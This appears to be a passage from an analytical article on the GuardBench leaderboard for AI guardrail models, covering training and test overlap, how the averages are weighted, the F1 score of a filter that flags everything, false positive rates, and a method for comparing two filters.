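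The article calls the gpt-oss entries an exploratory baseline, and this caution is needed because the models received different prompts. The general-purpose versions got a short instruction to decide whether a guardrail should block the text, with no list of unsafe categories. The gpt-oss-safeguard versions got a full policy with definitions, exceptions and six worked examples. Any gap between the two in the article's charts therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and the policy, which Bassani and Sanchez tried to separate.

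To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts one at a time, a lighter load than a busy product would impose, and timed the full response. It ran the models on its own recent NVIDIA chips, except for OpenAI's moderation service, whose time isn't directly comparable because it had to be reached over the internet. Artificial Analysis plotted the times against F1 and concluded that no single guardrail is best and that the most accurate one may be too slow or expensive to run on every request.

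NVIDIA, the partner in this work, made four of the 15 models. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, but does not say what NVIDIA contributed or whether NVIDIA influenced the choice of datasets. Because the datasets are open and the prompts are public, readers can rerun the accuracy test for every model with downloadable weights.

### Overlap between training and test data

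A model trained on examples from a dataset has an advantage when tested on other examples from it, because it has learned the annotators' habits as well as the task. The GuardBench paper marks three such scores with a star: MD-Judge's on BeaverTails and Toxic Chat, and Toxic Chat T5's on Toxic Chat. The advantage can be limited to that dataset. Toxic Chat T5 has the highest score on Toxic Chat, 0.822, but scores only 0.448 on BeaverTails and 0.421 on DynaHate. None of the much larger models in OpenAI's later test reached 0.822 on Toxic Chat, although the set-ups differ.

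Some stars are missing. Bassani and Sanchez say that the two ToxiGen classifiers were fine-tuned on ToxiGen, yet their scores on that dataset, 0.793 and 0.741, have no star. The scores on PromptsEN also have none, although about a sixth of that dataset is Toxic Chat. This overlap may explain part of MD-Judge's lead in English, and if so, its fall in the other languages looks larger than it should.

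It is harder to say how much such overlap inflates a score. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured a related problem, test texts that also occur in the training data. They compared all 736,803 training texts of their own small guardrail model with the benchmarks they had scored it on. The overlap was 3.2% for Toxic Chat, 0.42% for OpenAI's moderation set and 21.3% for the prompts of Aegis-2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. They then removed the overlapping texts and scored the model again. F1 on Toxic Chat changed by at most 0.017. On Aegis-2.0, removing exact matches left F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter rule lowered it to 0.809. The largest change was on a set of jailbreak attacks, where recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784, partly because the removal took out a whole type of attack.

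Repeated texts made little difference for that model. The audit covers no other model, and Oblakov and colleagues warn that their scan can't find translated or disguised texts. The audit also doesn't measure the kind of overlap that GuardBench marks with a star. Removing repeated texts doesn't remove what a model learned from a dataset's style and labels, which may be the larger advantage. Measuring that advantage would require training the same model twice, with and without the dataset's training examples. Until someone does this, the starred scores, and the two ToxiGen scores that should have a star, are best left out when ranking the models.

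## How to read the leaderboard and its scores

Bassani and Sanchez opened the public GuardBench leaderboard in 2025. A copy from that October ranks 15 guardrail models. Five were also in the 2024 comparison, with the same scores in both. The ten newer ones are six versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, two of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and two of Google's ShieldGemma. The copy leaves out the older content moderation models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose model that did well in the paper.

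Developers can't upload results themselves and have to contact Bassani and Sanchez. Hugging Face's *guardbench-leaderboard* page showed the board still running in March 2026, though its files had last changed about eight months earlier. The scores may be stored outside those files, so someone could have added models since then.

The leaderboard has six columns, each showing F1 scores multiplied by 100. PromptsEN covers the pooled English prompts, four more columns cover their translations, and ResponsesEN covers more than 33,000 chatbot answers in English. This table shows six of the models, and its last column is calculated from PromptsEN and ResponsesEN.

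| Place | Model | Average | PromptsEN | ResponsesEN | German prompts | Mean of the English columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.38 | 90.09 | 86.22 | 85.41 | 88.16 |
| 4 | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 84.33 | 87.31 | 85.51 | 82.86 | 86.41 |
| 5 | Llama Guard Defensive | 82.20 | 85.00 | 78.72 | 81.86 | 81.86 |
| 9 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.27 | 82.45 | 77.44 | 77.97 | 79.95 |
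| 10 | Llama Guard 2 | 75.95 | 82.76 | 77.62 | 72.80 | 80.19 |
| 11 | MD-Judge | 74.32 | 86.11 | 85.87 | 68.28 | 85.99 |

### What goes into the average

The average is the plain mean of the six columns. For the leader, that is:

$$\frac{90.09 + 86.22 + 85.41 + 85.35 + 84.84 + 86.36}{6} = 86.38$$

Translated prompts make up two thirds of the average, English prompts one sixth and chatbot answers one sixth. Because the same prompts appear in five languages, a wrong label on one of them can lower a good model's score in five columns.

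This weighting lowers MD-Judge's rank because the model is weak outside English. It ranks 11th on the average but would rank fifth on the two English columns, just ahead of Granite Guardian 3.2 3B (85.99 against 85.90). An operator with only English-speaking users should use those two columns instead of the average.

MD-Judge's score on responses needs to be discounted, because its developers trained it on BeaverTails, which very probably supplies a third of the data for that column. The board doesn't name the column's sources, but GuardBench has only two datasets of single-turn conversations, BeaverTails with 11,088 items and UnsafeQA with 22,180, for a total of 33,268. The scores also fit this explanation. In the paper, MD-Judge got 0.887 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on UnsafeQA, which average about 0.858 when weighted by the number of unsafe answers, and the board lists 85.87.

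By the same calculation, Mistral-7B-Instruct with MD-Judge's policy would average about 76.3 and rank tenth, ahead of both Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge.

The leaderboard gives scores to two decimals but no margins of error. *DynaGuard* (2025), a paper on another guardrail model, measured how much F1 varied between repeated runs on six other safety benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.5 to 1.9 points for Llama Guard 3 and 5.3 to 11.2 points for ShieldGemma. GuardBench scores may vary less, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is not a good reason to choose one filter over another.

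### The score for flagging everything

F1 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless filter would score. Take one that flags every text. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals *p*, the share of texts that are unsafe, so its F1 is:

$$F1_{\text{all-unsafe}} = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For the translated prompts, *p* is 0.61, so the all-unsafe baseline is 0.758, or 75.8 on the board's scale. For the responses, *p* is about 0.52 and the baseline is about 68.1. Neither the paper nor the board includes these baselines. They are calculated from the unsafe shares that Bassani and Sanchez list, which are rounded to whole percentages, so the first baseline could be anywhere from 75.4 to 76.2.

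Six of the 15 models score below the baseline on German prompts, including Llama Guard 2 (72.80) and MD-Judge (68.28). A filter that flags everything would average about 74.5 across all six columns, level with MD-Judge and clearly above the four models ranked below it: the original Llama Guard, both versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 1B.

The baseline varies a lot between datasets, so it has to be worked out for each one. The model scores here come from the 2024 paper.

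| Dataset | Unsafe share | All-unsafe baseline | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Chat | 7% | 0.131 | 0.422 | 0.577 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 31% | 0.473 | 0.761 | 0.658 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.611 | 0.891 | 0.783 |
| DICES 350 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.327 |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 0.710 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| ProsocialDialog | 60% | 0.750 | 0.383 | 0.792 |
| PromptsDE (German) | 61% | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.819 |

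Llama Guard 2 scores only 0.422 on Toxic Chat, but that is more than three times the baseline for that dataset. Its score on German prompts is higher but below the baseline for those prompts. Of the 13 entries in the paper, only Llama Guard Defensive and Mistral with MD-Judge's policy beat the baseline on ProsocialDialog.

A model that scores below the baseline may still be the better product. Llama Guard 2's German score means that it catches at least 57% of the unsafe prompts, possibly while flagging very few safe ones. The baseline scores higher but blocks every prompt. This difference is hard to see in F1 scores because most of the prompts in the pool are unsafe, unlike those a typical chatbot receives.

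High scores are ambiguous too. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's 90.09 on English prompts could mean that it catches 82% of the unsafe prompts and never flags a safe one, or that it catches every unsafe prompt but wrongly flags 34% of the safe ones. The leaderboard has no column that distinguishes these cases.

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) tested a guardrail model from the software company ServiceNow against its rivals on 11 safety datasets. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 7% of safe texts and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 5%. Four Granite Guardian models flagged between 13% and 21%, but these four didn't include the leaderboard's top model.

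Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe. At those rates, Granite Guardian 3.2 3B, ranked sixth, would catch 86 unsafe messages and wrongly block about 2,080 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, ranked ninth, would catch 68 and wrongly block about 500. Both would probably block fewer safe messages in real use, since some of the safe test texts are deliberately tricky. Many operators would still choose Llama Guard, but a service for children might prefer Granite Guardian because it catches more unsafe messages.

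A score below the baseline can also mean that a model is bad at telling safe content from unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 1B is last on the leaderboard. When Kang and colleagues tested it against 27 rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, its F1 was between 0.466 and 0.545 on every rule, about what random guessing would score on a set that is half unsafe.

### What IBM claimed

IBM announced its win a week after the leaderboard opened. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents the scores as results across GuardBench's 40 datasets. It also describes the benchmark as an independent test of how well guardrails detect harmful content, hallucinations (made-up or incorrect statements) and jailbreak attempts.

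The leaderboard uses 31 of GuardBench's 40 datasets: the 25 that Bassani and Sanchez combined into the English prompt pool, the four translated sets, and the two sets of responses. It leaves out the six sets of multi-turn conversations and three sets of prompts, including the cyberattack set MITRE. IBM trained Granite Guardian to detect hallucinations and jailbreaks, but GuardBench has no hallucination task and no jailbreak datasets, so the model's first place is not evidence that it detects either well.

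IBM also says that it cut an 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian down to 5 billion parameters, making it 1.4 times faster with no loss in accuracy. The leaderboard scores suggest a small loss. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B scores 2.1 points lower than the original 3.1 8B on English prompts and 0.7 points lower on responses. IBM may have measured accuracy on other data.

The result is still useful because researchers with no stake in the product ran the test, and Granite Guardian took six of the top ten places. IBM Research says the safety training was entirely in English. Even so, the leading model's score drops only 5.3 points from English to Italian, while MD-Judge's drops 19.7. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, credits the underlying multilingual language model. That is plausible, though the smaller Granite Guardian 3.0 2B loses 9.4 points, and the leading model's Italian score could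 be partly due to how often it flags content.

### Whether GuardBench became the standard

Judging by how developers tested new guardrail models, GuardBench had not become a standard test by mid-2026. Three papers from late 2025 and 2026 each use their own collection of test sets, and none cites GuardBench or reports a result from it.

Six of the 11 safety datasets in Kasundra and colleagues' test are also in GuardBench. The team translated its test sets into eight languages, including German, French, Italian and Spanish, because it said good multilingual benchmarks were scarce. It used MADLAD-400-3B-MT, the same model that Bassani and Sanchez used. GuardBench's translations already existed, but having to request access may have discouraged people from using them.

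Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, tested Alibaba's guardrail model on ten sets of prompts and seven of responses, plus separate sets for other languages and for attacks. Four of the ten prompt sets are in GuardBench. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, used nine benchmarks to test a much smaller model. They followed what they call a standard protocol, but it came from WildGuard, a guardrail model and dataset released in 2024, not GuardBench.

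The choice of test sets can decide which model ranks first. On the ten prompt sets, YuFeng-XGuard-8B averages 82.8, ahead of PolyGuard-7B (a guardrail model unrelated to the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark) at 79.4. Much of that lead comes from one test of wrongful flagging, where the scores are 41.9 and 10.3. Without that test, the averages are 87.3 and 87.1. Without S-Eval as well, PolyGuard-7B leads by 87.2 to 86.7. S-Eval was a major source of YuFeng-XGuard's training data, and several of the model's developers had helped create it. This doesn't show that the developers picked their tests to win, because there are good reasons to include a test of wrongful flagging. If outsiders chose a fixed collection of tests, developers couldn't pick ones that favor their own model.

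Other groups have continued to build their own benchmarks, among them Mo and colleagues and White Circle, which introduced *CircleGuardBench* as a "new standard". *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a guardrail that developers keep updating, uses its own selection of six public benchmarks. Researchers do know of GuardBench, since Kang and colleagues criticise it at length. But the October 2025 leaderboard lacks Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, which all three model papers include in their comparisons, so buyers can't use it for most of the comparisons they would now want to make.

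The overlap between collections allows a check on GuardBench's scores. Kasundra and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 2, and got 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.42 on Toxic Chat, 0.76 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.89 on XSTest. Bassani and Sanchez got the same four scores when rounded to two decimals. The two teams' scores on BeaverTails differ (0.73 and 0.755), but the teams used different numbers of samples.

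Some scores are harder to reproduce. *DynaGuard* measured an F1 of 64.5 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard on WildGuard's test, while the model's developers had reported 77.5. It also found that some of the model's outputs lacked the field with the verdict on the response, and how a team handles such incomplete outputs can produce a gap this large.

### Comparing two filters

A reader who has to choose between two filters can work through the following steps.

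1. Read the results for each dataset and pick the ones closest to the product. The leaderboard lists its detailed results as "coming soon". The paper has them for the five older models, but for the rest someone has to run the library. Check that both scores use the same metric and the same version of the data. On SimpleSafetyTests, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 0.97 in *AprielGuard* and an F1 of 98.5 in *YuFeng-XGuard*, and these are the same result. Mozilla.ai, in its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, builds this check into software: it counts two scores as comparable only if details such as the dataset revision match.

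2. Compute 2*p*/(1+*p*) for each dataset and put it beside the scores. If both filters are near or below it, F1 can't show which is better.

3. Find the false positive rate. If a paper gives only precision and recall, the unsafe share supplies the rest:

$$\text{False positive rate} = \text{Recall} \times \frac{1-\text{Precision}}{\text{Precision}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier 100-prompt F1 example, this gives 26%, the same as counting the prompts directly. Artificial Analysis plots the share of unsafe texts caught against the share of safe texts let through, because the right balance depends on the product.

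4. Look up what each filter was trained on, and set aside results on the same datasets. This includes translations: Lin and colleagues trained YuFeng-XGuard on BeaverTails in many languages, then reported its score on BeaverTails.

5. Run both filters on the product's own traffic, with the policy and threshold that will be used in practice. About 750 randomly chosen harmless messages are enough to measure a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point either way. Unsafe messages are harder to collect, because at a rate of 1% it takes 10,000 messages to find 100. The team behind *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* built a test set from production traffic for each new kind of threat and kept it separate from the training data. A smaller operator can start by reading the messages on which the two filters disagree, which shows what each one gets wrong, although it misses the unsafe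 messages that both let through.
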